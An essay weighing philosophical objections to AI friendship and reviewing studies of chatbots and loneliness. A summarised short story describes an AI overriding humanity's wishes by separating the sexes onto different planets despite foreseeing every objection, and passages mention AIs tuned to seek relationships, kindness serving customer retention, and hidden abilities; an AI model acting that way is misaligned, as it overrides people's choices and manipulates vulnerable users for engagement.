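In the University of Minnesota's *Has Being Human Fallen Out of Style?*, Valerie Tiberius, a philosopher who studies well-being, calls a friendship ideal when two people are close, enjoy doing things together, and each care about the other for that person's own sake. Chatbots can't be ideal friends because they can't care about us, at least at this stage of their development. She adds that many human friendships aren't ideal either, and that a chatbot can be fun, give helpful advice and teach some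 people to be better at conversation. In her book *Artificially Yours* (2026), she writes that relationships even with advanced AI are highly unlikely to be good in all the ways that human friendships are.

On this objection, caring matters even if the behaviour is the same. Lott and Hasselberger (2025), in *With Friends Like These*, describe a vet who looks after animals extremely well, but only for the money, and who would just as willingly kill them if that paid better. If you found out that your closest friend had always seen you that way, you would stop regarding her as a friend, however kind she had been.

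But the vet in this example doesn't care and is also dangerous, since he would act differently if the incentives changed. To find out whether caring matters by itself, we need a case in which good treatment is guaranteed.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank and believed it was all happening. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. If he is right, people want to have a friend as well as to feel that they have one, and someone could feel completely satisfied without getting what they want.

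People might refuse partly because they prefer the life they already have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard instead asked people to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, then asked whether they would like to leave. About half chose to stay.

An AI companion also differs from Nozick's machine in two ways. The person in the tank only seems to do things, whereas Halina's AI really does improve her drafts. And Halina knows she is talking to an AI, while people in the machine forget that they are in it. Only the AI's affection might be unreal, and the thought experiment doesn't show how much a life loses when only that is missing.

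### Judging friends by what they do

The philosopher John Danaher defends the possibility of friendship with robots in an essay for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. He describes American soldiers in Iraq who held a funeral with a 21-gun salute for Boomer, a bomb-disposal robot that had saved their lives. He later developed his case in *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019).

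Danaher starts from Aristotle, who distinguished friendships based on usefulness or pleasure from a rarer kind based on the friends' characters. Danaher discusses four of the conditions philosophers have proposed for the rarer kind. The friends must share values and interests, present themselves honestly, regard each other as equals, and spend time together in varied circumstances. Critics say a robot can't meet these conditions because it has no inner life.

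Danaher replies that we have no access to a human friend's inner life either: "All we ever have to go on is their performance." Present robots don't perform well enough, but he thinks we could be friends in the full sense with one that was indistinguishable from a human friend. He also doesn't see why a robot would be deceiving us if everything it did confirmed that it cared. It might turn out to serve its manufacturer, he says, but human friends betray people too.

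In *Against the Possibility of AI-Human Friendship*, Klingsheim (2025) objects that Danaher confuses the evidence for friendship with friendship itself. She imagines Ala, who says he cares about Pia and acts as if he does, but only because her social status protects his own. Pia has every reason to believe he is her friend, but he isn't. Klingsheim adds that behaviour is better evidence about people than about AIs, because people who don't care usually give themselves away eventually.

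Ten years of kindness is strong evidence that a person cares about you, but almost no evidence that an AI trained to be kind does. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds that a person cares about you start out even. Someone who cares has a 90% chance of treating you kindly for ten years, and someone who doesn't has a 2% chance, because pretending is tiring and eventually stops being worthwhile. After ten kind years, the odds that the person cares are 45 to 1. If a company has trained an AI to be kind, it will almost certainly be kind for ten years whether it cares or not, so odds that started even will still be about even.

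The same standard of evidence gives different answers for people and AIs, so Danaher can't object that we are applying a double standard. Even odds would still leave it open that the AI cares. In his essay for the Institute for Ethics in AI, Prvulovich argues that we know enough about AIs to go further. We don't believe that an actor on stage is heartbroken, however good the performance, because we know he is acting. Likewise, we know that language models learn statistical patterns in text and predict the next piece of it, and Prvulovich thinks these are the wrong materials for feelings. This is more an intuition than an argument. Brain cells passing charged particles through their membranes don't sound like the right materials either, and a superintelligence might work quite differently from today's models.

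### Whether caring requires feelings

Weijers and Munn (2022) argue in *Human-AI friendship* that what matters in friendship is wanting good things for your friend and acting accordingly. They treat feelings such as joy at a friend's successes as only a proxy for this, whereas most philosophers think friends must have such feelings.

Weijers and Munn imagine that Charlie has lost a loved one. Shelly, who feels everything strongly, is so upset that she needs as much support as he does. Sam feels much less, but he turns up and helps. Sam is at least as good a friend, although Shelly feels more. They also mention depersonalisation disorder, which can leave people unable to feel love. One person who had recovered from it said they had known that they loved their family, but only "academically". It would be harsh to conclude that people with this condition can't be anyone's friend.

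On their own account, friendship requires just two things:

- Each friend has positive intentions towards the other.
- Their interactions are, on balance, clearly rewarding for both.

The first condition excludes a con artist who charms someone for months in order to rob them, and the second excludes two colleagues who wish each other well but find each other dull.

Weijers and Munn think that an AI can satisfy both conditions without feeling anything. If its goals include your good, it functions as if it wanted good things for you. If it learns from your ratings, a good rating functions as a reward. They conclude that some users of the companion app Replika already have AI friends. To the objection that the AI only likes you because somebody programmed it to, they reply that genes and upbringing have programmed people's preferences too.

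Prvulovich thinks this account counts too many relationships as friendships. A nurse may want the best for you and take good care of you, and you may both enjoy your conversations, without the two of you being friends. He thinks people want a friend to have singled them out. An AI would not have singled out its user, since it would have been just as devoted to whoever had signed up instead. This would be true even if it were more devoted than any human friend, with the user's good as its only ultimate goal, which Weijers and Munn point out is possible.

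The argument is weakest where it moves from muted feelings to no feelings. Someone with depersonalisation disorder still has a point of view from which their family matters. A program with a goal may have no point of view at all, so the fact that such a person can be a friend doesn't show that the program can.

Their account also makes friendship depend on what the AI was trained to pursue. If a company rewarded its chatbot for keeping customers, and the chatbot's kindness was a means to that, the chatbot would resemble the con artist. A superintelligence whose goal really was your good would meet their standard, and nobody would have to settle whether it was conscious. An AI could satisfy this account more easily than any other account of friendship in this debate.

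### Whether you can care about an AI

Lott and Hasselberger agree that chatbots don't care about people, but their main argument is about whether a person can be a friend to a chatbot. Being a friend to something means caring about its good for its own sake, which is possible only if it has a good of its own. An AI companion doesn't have one, so you can't be a friend to it, and the two of you can't be friends.

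They explain what it means to have a good of one's own by comparing a car with a camel. Both can be harmed, a car by sand in the fuel line and a camel by cyanide. But you can't explain what a car is for without mentioning what people want from it, whereas you can explain what a camel's heart is for by talking only about the camel. A car is in good condition if it serves our purposes, and a camel is in good condition if it is living well as a camel.

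Aristotle made a similar point in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He thought it would be ridiculous to wish a bottle of wine well. At most you hope it keeps, so that you can drink it.

Users might answer that they love the character they talk to, not the software. Lott and Hasselberger reply with an invented chatbot called Lamentbot, which imitates a person in despair so that therapists can practise on it. If a virus made Lamentbot cheerful, its engineers would have to repair it. The repair would be good for the program but terrible for the character if he were real, because it would return him to despair. He isn't real, though, and he exists to train therapists. Replika's characters likewise exist to comfort customers. When Replika's maker removed erotic role-play in 2023, users had reason to be upset about what they had lost, but on this view they would have been confused to worry that the chatbots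 were suffering.

Some users say they do care about their chatbot for its own sake. Lott and Hasselberger compare them to a man who says he is terrified of a water bottle but insists it isn't dangerous. His heart may be racing, but it is hard to call this fear. Caring about something for its own sake similarly involves believing that things can go well or badly for it.

Helton (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, a guest post on the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, reaches the same conclusion with a slightly different argument. She grants that a user may be passionately attached to a chatbot and want to benefit it. But friends must also be disposed to care for each other, and she thinks having this disposition depends partly on who would receive the care. Maintaining a swimming pool serves only the interests of the people who swim in it. Similarly, she argues, someone who tries to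 look after a chatbot for its own sake fails, because it has no interests of its own.

Weijers and Munn think that people do care about lifeless things for their own sake. They mention rivers, ecosystems, and a person who lovingly restores a car, sells it, and hopes the new owner will look after it. Lott and Hasselberger have a good answer about the car. Its restorer probably loves its lines or its history, and if he denied all such interests and said he was thinking only of the car, we would wonder whether he believed it was alive. Rivers are a harder case for them, because nobody made rivers for a purpose. Lott and Hasselberger leave open whether only living things can have a good of their own.

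Lott and Hasselberger's argument covers the AI systems that exist now, and it isn't clear how far it applies to later ones. Being made for a purpose can't be what disqualifies an AI as a friend. They accept that people can breed gentle dogs to be companions, or use IVF to have children whom they will love, because the result is a living being and not a mere tool. A superintelligence might also be more than a tool if it pursued projects nobody had given it and it mattered to the superintelligence whether they succeeded. Someone could then care about it for its own sake, but its owner might have to stop thinking of it as a product.

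### People who need to be needed

An AI that gave Tomas everything he wanted might still leave him no way to give anything in return. Lott and Hasselberger argue that people thrive by loving others as well as by being loved. Close friendships call for patience, forgiveness and sacrifice, and people become better at these by practising them. Users sometimes praise AI companions because they require no sacrifice. Lott and Hasselberger also quote the gerontologist Christine Victor, who doubts that AI would relieve loneliness, partly because older people's relationships give them a chance to contribute.

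Aristotle thought friendship consists more in loving than in being loved. His example was mothers who give their children to others to raise and go on loving them without expecting love in return.

An AI could tell Tomas that it was stuck on a crossword clue, and he might enjoy solving it until he remembered that the AI didn't need his help. Only he can tell it some things, such as what his father was like, but if it wants to know them only to be better company for him, he is still the only one who benefits.

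A superintelligence might do better by finding someone who does need Tomas. Perhaps a widower two streets away can't drive any more and has a hospital appointment on Thursday, and the AI could introduce them. Whether this counts as the AI meeting Tomas's need depends on how strictly we read the capability claim, since the widower would be providing what Tomas lacked.

### A need for one particular person

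After her brother's death, Halina wants him, not someone like him. Some adopted people who love the parents who raised them still look for their birth parents, and a better parent wouldn't end the search. If social needs include the need for a particular person, no companion can meet all of them.

Baumeister and Leary expect that new friends can eventually replace lost ones, which suggests that the need to belong isn't a need for particular people. On that view, Halina's need for close relationships can still be met after her brother's death if she has or finds others, and her longing for him is grief, which is separate from that need. This is plausible up to a point, but few bereaved people would accept that their trouble was just a need someone else could meet.

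An AI could imitate Halina's brother. Replika's maker originally built it to mimic people who had died, and a superintelligence with all of his messages might do this uncannily well. She might find some comfort in it. But she would know it wasn't him, and if she came to believe it was, most of us would think something terrible had happened to her.

This objection doesn't favour human companions over artificial ones, since no new human friend could be her brother either. People can also come to need one particular AI. Cheong (2026), in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?*, quotes a user who had been "happily married" to an AI husband for ten months and couldn't stop crying when he rejected them after the company changed the model. Even a newer model that was better company by every measure would not have consoled them.

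### Friendship with a god

In Book VIII, chapter 7 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle allows for friendships between unequals, such as parents and children or rulers and subjects, in which each side gives the kind and amount of affection that suits its position. But when the gap in virtue, wealth or anything else becomes very large, he says, people stop being friends and don't even expect to be. The gods are his clearest example, because they surpass us in every good thing. He admits that nobody can say exactly how large a gap rules out friendship.

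He then asks whether friends, who wish each other well, also wish each other the greatest good, which would be to become a god. If the wish came true, each would lose a friend.

A superintelligence would be far better than the best people at nearly everything, so it sounds much like one of Aristotle's gods. But large gaps in ability don't always prevent friendship. A brilliant surgeon can be close friends with a man who can't follow her work, because they share a great deal else, such as growing old, worrying about their children and playing tennis. It is less clear what Tomas would share with a superintelligence.

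Danaher's version of the equality condition requires only that friends *perceive* themselves as equals. A superintelligence could create that perception by hiding most of its abilities, as an adult does when playing draughts with a child. But Danaher also requires honest self-presentation for the highest kind of friendship, and an AI that hid its abilities would fail that condition.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) is concerned with inequality of power. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that someone dominates you if they can interfere in your choices as they please, whether or not they ever do. A kind owner may let a pet roam the house, but the pet can do so only as long as the owner allows it. Sparrow thinks that people living alongside a superintelligence would be in the same position, even if it always wished them well. They would be free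 only if it were unable to act against them, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a being so much cleverer than its makers.

Pettit suggests a practical test of freedom from domination, which is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to fail this test with a superintelligence because they would have a strong incentive to please it, much as dogs and cats try to please the people who feed them. If Tomas depended on an AI's goodwill for his income and safety, he might not dare tell it that its stories were boring, and that would be bad for any friendship.

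But Sparrow's argument is about freedom, and it would apply just as well to people who never spoke to an AI companion. His own comparison suggests that a dominated creature can have its social needs met, since a well-loved dog is unfree in Pettit's sense but doesn't seem lonely.

### If the AI were conscious

The objection that an AI has no good of its own would not apply to a conscious AI. If it could enjoy things and suffer, its life could go well or badly for it, and Tomas could care about that.

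Consciousness alone wouldn't remove the objection that an AI doesn't care, because a conscious AI might be indifferent to Tomas or secretly dislike him. It also might not need anything from him. It still couldn't be Halina's brother, and it would be as far above them both as before.

Making the companion conscious would raise another problem. Klingsheim argues that an AI capable of autonomous care would be a person, or significantly similar to one, so if companies made and sold such AIs, they would be selling slaves. A friendship between a slave and an owner is badly compromised, if it is possible at all. In her example, Anya buys an AI called Em for company. Em comes to care for Anya, and Anya likes Em, but she decides to sell her to buy a new car. The sale is sinister because Em has the capacities that make her a possible friend.

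Aristotle wrote that a master can't be friends with a slave as a slave, since a slave is a living tool, but can be friends with him as a human being. He didn't conclude that masters should free their friends, but most readers today would, and the same reasoning would apply to Em.

Suppose nobody may sell Em, but her makers still designed her to want Anya's friendship. Weijers and Munn could repeat that genes and upbringing design people's affections too. But preferences that nobody chose differ from preferences that somebody chose for you because they were profitable. Designing Em this way might be wrong even if she is happy. An editor's note to a post by the philosopher Alexis Elder (2016) mentions a related problem that Schwitzgebel has discussed, about fully conscious robots that will always cheerfully sacrifice themselves for humans. Their cheerfulness makes the arrangement look worse,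 because it means they will never object.

The user would also have new duties. Tomas goes months without speaking to his companion. At present this harms nobody, but if the companion were conscious and longed for his company, he would be neglecting someone who had no other friend. The companion's makers could remove the longing, but then it would hardly want his friendship. They could let it make other friends and leave him if it liked, but then he would again have a friend he couldn't rely on.

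So the more fully an AI met the demand for a friend who really cares, the harder it would be to justify making one for every lonely person. Until robots are capable of real friendship, Elder also wants designers to avoid making false friends that fool vulnerable patients. She approves of Paro, a robot seal, partly because few people have met a seal and so they are less likely to mistake Paro for a real one.

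### Objections to a companion that works

Other writers object even though they accept that an AI could relieve loneliness, or even be an ideal partner. In her second guest post, *AI and the Degradation of the Human Capacity for Friendship* (2026), Helton says she thinks that trying to exercise the capacity for friendship with a chatbot is bad for people in itself, because the attempt is bound to fail. Similarly, if someone keeps blocking your way along the pavement, that is bad for you even if you had nowhere important to go. Helton allows that a very isolated person might gain so much from a chatbot that the relationship is worthwhile overall, but the failure still counts against it.

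Her argument applies even to people who know that the chatbot doesn't care, so long as they experience it as caring. One commenter on the post found this hard to accept. If you ask a friend to tie your legs together for a comedy act, he stops you from walking, but he doesn't wrong you, because you wanted him to do it. Someone who knowingly talks to a chatbot as if it were a friend, to feel less lonely, may also be getting what they want. Ruby Jean Hornsby, in a doctoral thesis on friendship with robots, similarly distinguishes users who believe that a robot is their friend, whom she calls delusional, from those who only imagine it, who are playing a game.

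Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Interpersonal Entanglement* (2009) imagines that technology could give everyone an ideal romantic partner that isn't sentient. He grants that such partners would be optimised for their users, whereas evolution didn't design men and women to make each other happy, and on average the two sexes want somewhat different things. But he thinks romance may be the most complicated thing people do, because it involves two minds that respond to each other's feelings. Romance with a mindless partner would be simpler, and he fears that a species that simplified its life in this way would lose much of what makes it worth living. He would prefer to change men and women slightly so that they suit each other better, without making anyone to order.

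A commenter replied that Yudkowsky was imagining partners who were too easy. A chess computer isn't sentient, but a strong player may find it a more interesting opponent than any human, and a well-designed partner might likewise be demanding. This answers the worry that such partners would be too simple better than the worry that they would have no minds, since the user would still be sympathizing with nobody. Yudkowsky himself admits that he can't quite argue that his wish should bind people who don't share it.

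His short story *Failed Utopia #4-2*, also from January 2009, shows what might happen if a superintelligence didn't ask them. An AI that its programmer got almost right decides that men and women will be happier apart. It moves the men to Mars and the women to Venus, improves their health, and gives them partners made to complement them. These partners seem to be sentient, a case the essay had set aside because it raises further objections. The AI can predict every argument against its plan but carries the plan out anyway. Within minutes, 89.8% of humanity wants the AI dead. It will shut down at 90%, one of 107 precautions the programmer took.

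The people in the story want their own husbands and wives, even though the new partners may well suit them better. The story therefore also illustrates the need for a particular person, which an AI can't meet by finding or making someone more compatible.

Cheong grants even more than Yudkowsky does. She assumes a superintelligence that is safe, reliable and emotionally capable, and asks whether the law should let people marry it. Her example is Brad, a rich and lonely novelist who pays five million dollars for a companion called Amer. Amer runs his days, reads his manuscripts and becomes the love of his life. At 63, Brad adopts his orphaned nephew, Christopher, and Amer helps raise him. Years later, as Brad's memory starts to fail, he wants to give Amer the power to make decisions for them both. Then Christopher's grandparents sue for custody, and their lawyers demand everything Amer has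 recorded in 28 years.

Cheong sympathises with Brad, but she would still refuse to let him marry Amer, for three main reasons:

- Marriage joins two families, who then help each other through illness and debt. Amer has no family to bring.
- A spouse can leave, so staying means something. Amer stays for as long as somebody pays.
- The company that makes Amer is always inside the relationship. It can change her personality, and it has reason to profit from what Brad tells her.

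She would instead meet Brad's practical needs through powers of attorney, trusts, and laws that protect a companion's records because they are so intimate.

Cheong's first reason is about what marriage does for society, and Brad might be happy with a partner who had no relatives. Her third would be weaker if he could run Amer on his own computer, although Cheong replies that the original developers' choices would still be built into Amer. She comes closest to denying that Amer meets Brad's need in her second reason. She draws on the philosophers Alain Badiou and Byung-Chul Han, who think that love requires risk and a partner who is truly different from oneself, and concludes that Brad's relationship with Amer falls short of love. But a parent's love is no less real for being dependable, so I doubt that every kind of love needs that risk.

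### Which objections deny that the need is met

Sorting the objections by what they deny shows how little they have in common:

| Objection | Could the person feel satisfied? | Would the need actually be met? | If the AI were conscious |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI must care about the person | Yes, if its not caring doesn't spoil the feeling | No | Lapses only if it also cared |
| The AI must have a good of its own | Yes | No | Lapses |
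| The person needs to be needed | Yes, while the AI's requests are convincing | No | Lapses only if it needed something the person could give |
| The need is for one particular person | Only through deception | No | Remains |
| Friends can't be too unequal | Yes | No for Aristotle; Sparrow objects to the loss of freedom | Remains |
| An ideal artificial partner would make life poorer or weaken society | Yes | Perhaps | Becomes partly a question of how people treat the AI |

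Only the need for a particular person directly rules out feeling satisfied. If an AI doesn't care about the user, that can rule it out indirectly. Baumeister and Leary thought that people must believe that someone cares about them, and a user who is sure that nobody does may get little comfort from kind words. Helton points out that people can feel cared for even when they believe they aren't. Experiments can measure how often this happens by telling some people that a message came from an AI and others that it came from a person.

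The objections that deny actual satisfaction depend on what counts as a need. Suppose that Halina had lived to ninety with no company except her AI, and had been healthy, sensible and content throughout. By the psychologists' standard of lasting damage, it would be hard to find an unmet need. Lott and Hasselberger could still say that she had gone without a friend, and that friendship is one of the best things in life. Both judgments could be right, because people can miss out on a great good without suffering any damage. Anyone who says that Halina's need went unmet must also claim either that the damage would show up eventually, which is an empirical claim, or that a need can go unmet without ever causing damage.

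## What experiments with AI companions have found

If an AI friend eventually leaves people worse off, the harm should be measurable. Researchers have begun to look for it, but most of their experiments run for between 15 minutes and four weeks, much less time than a friendship lasts. The experiments also measure felt satisfaction by asking people how lonely they are or how close they feel to a partner, and the answers can't show whether the partner cares.

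### Fifteen minutes with a stranger

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) compared how close people felt to a human stranger and to an AI. It used the Fast Friends Procedure, which psychologists designed to create closeness quickly by having two strangers take turns answering personal questions. The 492 participants, all students at German universities, each answered eight questions in writing and, after each answer, read their partner's answer to the same question. Some got small-talk questions and others got deep ones, such as what their most treasured memory was. Afterwards they showed how close they felt to their partner by picking one of nine pictures of two circles, each with more overlap than the last.

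The researchers collected the partner's answers in advance, so they were the same whatever the participant wrote. The human answers came from students in a laboratory. The researchers got the AI's answers in February 2024 by asking PaLM 2, a Google language model, to invent six students and reply as them.

In the first study, all 322 participants believed that their partner was human. After the deep questions, those who had read the AI's answers rated their closeness at 4.48 on average, compared with 3.85 for those who had read a real student's, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. After small talk, those who had read human answers gave the higher ratings, though that difference could have been due to chance. In the deep conversations, the AI's answers contained more words about the self, feelings and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of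 these words. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back from strangers because opening up is risky, and that an AI does not face that risk.

The second study added 170 people who were told that their partner was an AI, although half of them were really reading human answers. The paper reports averages for each label and each source, from which one can work out roughly how the four groups compare:

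| Deep questions | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written by a human | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| Answers written by the AI | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

The table seems to support the claim in the paper's title that the AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human", but each group had only about 80 people, and the test of whether the AI's advantage depended on the label was inconclusive (p = .155). The evidence is firmer that the AI label lowered closeness overall, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. People who thought they were writing to an AI also wrote less, averaging 182 words instead of 198.

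The most useful comparison for the dispute about AI friends is between the two groups who were told truthfully whether an AI or a human wrote the answers they read. People who knew the answers came from an AI felt nearly as close to it as people who knew the answers came from a human felt to that person. This is a real success for the AI, but it also shows how little it takes to produce this kind of closeness, since the AI had not read anything the participants wrote and so can't have understood them.

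Other researchers have found a stronger effect of the label. Kleinert and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Yin, Jia and Wakslak in which people read replies to a description of an emotional situation. They preferred the AI's replies to human ones until they realised that an AI had written them, and then their preference reversed. The reversal may be more than prejudice, since kind words are better evidence of caring when they come from a person.

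De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, measured loneliness instead of closeness. In April 2023 they paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways, and asked how lonely they felt before and after, on a scale up to 100:

| How people spent 15 minutes | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
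| Chatting with an AI | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The AI did about as well as the other participant, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference, and the human was a stranger doing a paid task. The second row is hard to compare with the others because the researchers kept only the 37% of that group who believed the deception, and these were the people who were easiest to convince.

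People in the AI group had also expected to feel lonelier afterwards than they did. This fits Wilson and Gilbert's finding that people are poor at predicting their own feelings, so someone who says a chatbot could never comfort them may be wrong.

The chatbot ran on text-davinci-003, a model from the GPT-3 family. In May 2024 De Freitas and colleagues ran a larger experiment to find out what reduced loneliness. They gave 1,381 people one of three GPT-4 chatbots with different instructions. The first was a caring companion, the second was a general assistant that offered no emotional replies, and the third could only help with grammar, arithmetic and converting units. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't fall with the third.

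Participants also rated how heard they felt, using statements such as "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". The companion averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. In the researchers' analysis, feeling heard accounted for more of the companion's advantage than its conversational skill did. This is close to what Reis's work on responsiveness would predict if a chatbot took the partner's place.

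People asked about loneliness before they chat may guess what the experimenter hopes to find, which could have skewed these results. A follow-up with 713 people therefore measured loneliness only afterwards. Those who had talked to the companion scored 25.6 and those who had used the limited chatbot scored 36.9, a slightly larger gap than before.

### What happens over days and weeks

These experiments don't show how long the comfort lasts. De Freitas and colleagues tested this in April 2024 with an improved chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and kept a short summary of what it had learned about each user. Some participants talked to it for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions each day.

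Loneliness fell after the daily chat on all seven days, from 36.6 to 30.7 on average, but most of each drop had disappeared by the next day. Loneliness also declined gradually over the week in the control group, which the researchers suggest may be because being asked every day how you feel seems caring. The trial therefore shows that the chatbot relieved loneliness briefly each day, but gives much less reason to think that people became less lonely between chats.

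Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues compared a chatbot with a human over two weeks. Their participants were 296 students in their first term at university, when many people are lonely. The researchers split the students into three groups, according to *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, a summary from the University of British Columbia, where Li and Dunn work. One group texted another first-year student every day, one talked to a chatbot called Sam, and one wrote a single sentence in a journal. The researchers designed Sam, which ran on GPT-4o, to be an ideal supportive friend, according to *Singurătatea nu se tratează cu AI*, a Romanian news article from Adevărul.

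Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, by about 9%. Over the two weeks, talking to Sam was no better than keeping the journal at reducing loneliness, although students were in a less negative mood after a chat with Sam than after writing in the journal.

Sam's replies contained more signs of understanding and care than the human partners' messages did, so the warmth students received does not seem to explain why the human partners did better. Students were more likely to respond warmly to a human partner, and Li suggests that feeling less lonely may depend on being able to look after somebody as well as being looked after. This matches the argument that people need to be needed. But the researchers did not vary whether a partner needed anything, so this explanation is still a guess.

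Another possible explanation is that the paired students met in person at the start, which Metko mentions in a newsletter about the study. Unlike Sam's users, each of them then had an acquaintance they might run into on campus. The trial shows that a new acquaintance is better than a chatbot for first-year students, who have plenty of chances to turn an acquaintance into a friend. Dunn points out that an AI might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly people.

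A larger trial by OpenAI and MIT, which also used GPT-4o, followed 981 people for four weeks and more than 300,000 messages (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers varied whether people typed or used one of two voices, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or on any subject. None of these differences had a significant effect on loneliness. But every group used the chatbot, so comparing them can't show whether using it made people more or less lonely than they would have been without it.

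The strongest evidence against AI companionship comes from a French trial that was much bigger than the other trials. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked a randomly chosen half of their 12,365 participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. Those who talked to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed, and ate more dinners alone. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, a Fortune article about the trial (Osmonbekov, 2026), adds that they rated the conversations as pleasant but spent less time in person with friends and family.

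Fréget told Fortune that some conversations with an AI may feed a grievance or prolong brooding, making the person a little less inclined to go out or ring someone. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago who was not involved in the trial, thinks instead that a chatbot can't give people the sense that somebody knows them, because "there's nothing there". If so, it is odd that people gave De Freitas's companion 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard. They may have felt heard for a quarter of an hour without feeling known, which probably takes longer and may depend more on what they believe about the listener.

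The French trial was designed to detect very small effects. Its registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), reports that the trial could detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations if 8,000 people finished. An effect of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 52nd. So the harm could be real, consistent across several measures and still too small for most participants to notice. It would matter more if it kept accumulating, but a 28-day trial can't show whether it does.

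The people in the French trial also used the chatbot because they were told to. Discussing her marriage with a chatbot every day may make someone dwell on it if she would never have chosen to do so. Her experience is weak evidence about someone like Halina, who talks to her AI because she likes to.

Osmonbekov also mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported feeling less lonely. This fits Dunn's suggestion about isolated people. But loneliness also fell in De Freitas's control group, so the pilot, in which everyone had the chatbot, is weak evidence that the chatbot caused the fall.

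### Taking the AI away

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, reversed the usual design by paying people to stop using AI assistants. They recruited 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. Between May and July 2026, one group stopped for 14 days and the control group for one day, with a browser extension blocking 36 services.

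The people who went two weeks without AI were 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the control group. They also saw more people in person and felt more supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations, although many people had dropped out by then.

Hardly any of the participants had been using ChatGPT as a friend. About 84% used it mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked family members for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. Asking a relative for a recipe may also lead to a longer conversation about family news.

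Zhao and colleagues are rightly cautious about this explanation. Only 7.7% of participants who gave up AI for two weeks mentioned asking people for help they would otherwise have sought from AI, and 42% noticed little or no change in their social lives. Participants also knew which group they were in. All of them had been willing to give up AI for $40 a week, so people who relied on it for company may well not have signed up.

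Two weeks without AI had no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Zhao and colleagues say this is in line with earlier trials of similar length, including one by Kirk and colleagues on AIs that seek a relationship with the user. Kirk's team used steering vectors, which strengthen or weaken a trait by adjusting a model's internal activity. A more relationship-seeking AI can make people want its company without measurably improving their well-being, as would be expected if a companion learns from how much people want to talk to it.

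### People who already have companions

Trials that give participants a chatbot mostly recruit people who weren't looking for an AI friend. Studies of existing users include people who wanted one, but existing users differ from everyone else in ways that are hard to separate from the effects of the AI.

Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults for a year and found that lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and that doing so predicted more loneliness later (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Folk says both links were small. He compares chatbots to junk food, which is pleasant at the time but a poor substitute for a meal.

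PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) describes a Stanford study of more than 1,000 users of the companion platform Character.AI. Intense use was associated with lower well-being among people with few friends and relatives to confide in, the group AI companions are supposed to help most. But the study compared users at a single point in time, so it can't show whether intense use lowered their well-being or whether people who were already doing worse turned to the chatbots.

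Researchers at Aalto University in Finland tried to separate the effects of AI companions from the circumstances that lead people to use them. They compared what nearly 2,000 Replika users had posted on Reddit in the year before they started using the companion and the year after, then compared the changes with those of control groups. The users wrote more about relationships afterwards, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Following people over time gives better evidence than observing them once, but other events in their lives could still explain the changes. In interviews, 18 users said they had turned to AI during loneliness, bereavement or a breakup. Someone who downloads Replika the week after a divorce will probably write sadder posts that year whether or not they use it.

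Another study bears on how closely a companion has to fit one person. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 110 people who already had AI companions a generic chatbot to talk to once a week for four weeks. At first they saw the chatbot quite differently from their own companions, but by the third week their views of the two had begun to converge.

One reading is that most of what people experience in an AI companion comes from the people themselves, so someone inclined to see a mind in one chatbot will soon see one in the next. If that is right, fitting an AI to its user may matter less than Barnett's supporters suppose, at least for the people most open to having an AI companion. But the study compared people's questionnaire ratings of the two chatbots and did not test whether they would swap one for the other.

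### When the company changes the companion

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and replaced GPT-4o, which many users had come to regard as a friend or partner. *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) studied the reaction on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community for people with romantic AI companions. The study analysed 41,867 posts and comments, and included a survey of 43 people and interviews with 13.

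Before the change, the language in the community had been growing slightly more positive. Afterwards it grew more negative, and writers sounded as if they had less control. About a third of the discussion analysed concerned model changes or ways of coping with them. Users said the new model lacked GPT-4o's humour and spontaneity, and that its safety rules changed how their companion spoke to them. One described the companion as "lobotomized". Others thought the replacement was an improvement, and one was glad the companion was no longer mindlessly flattering.

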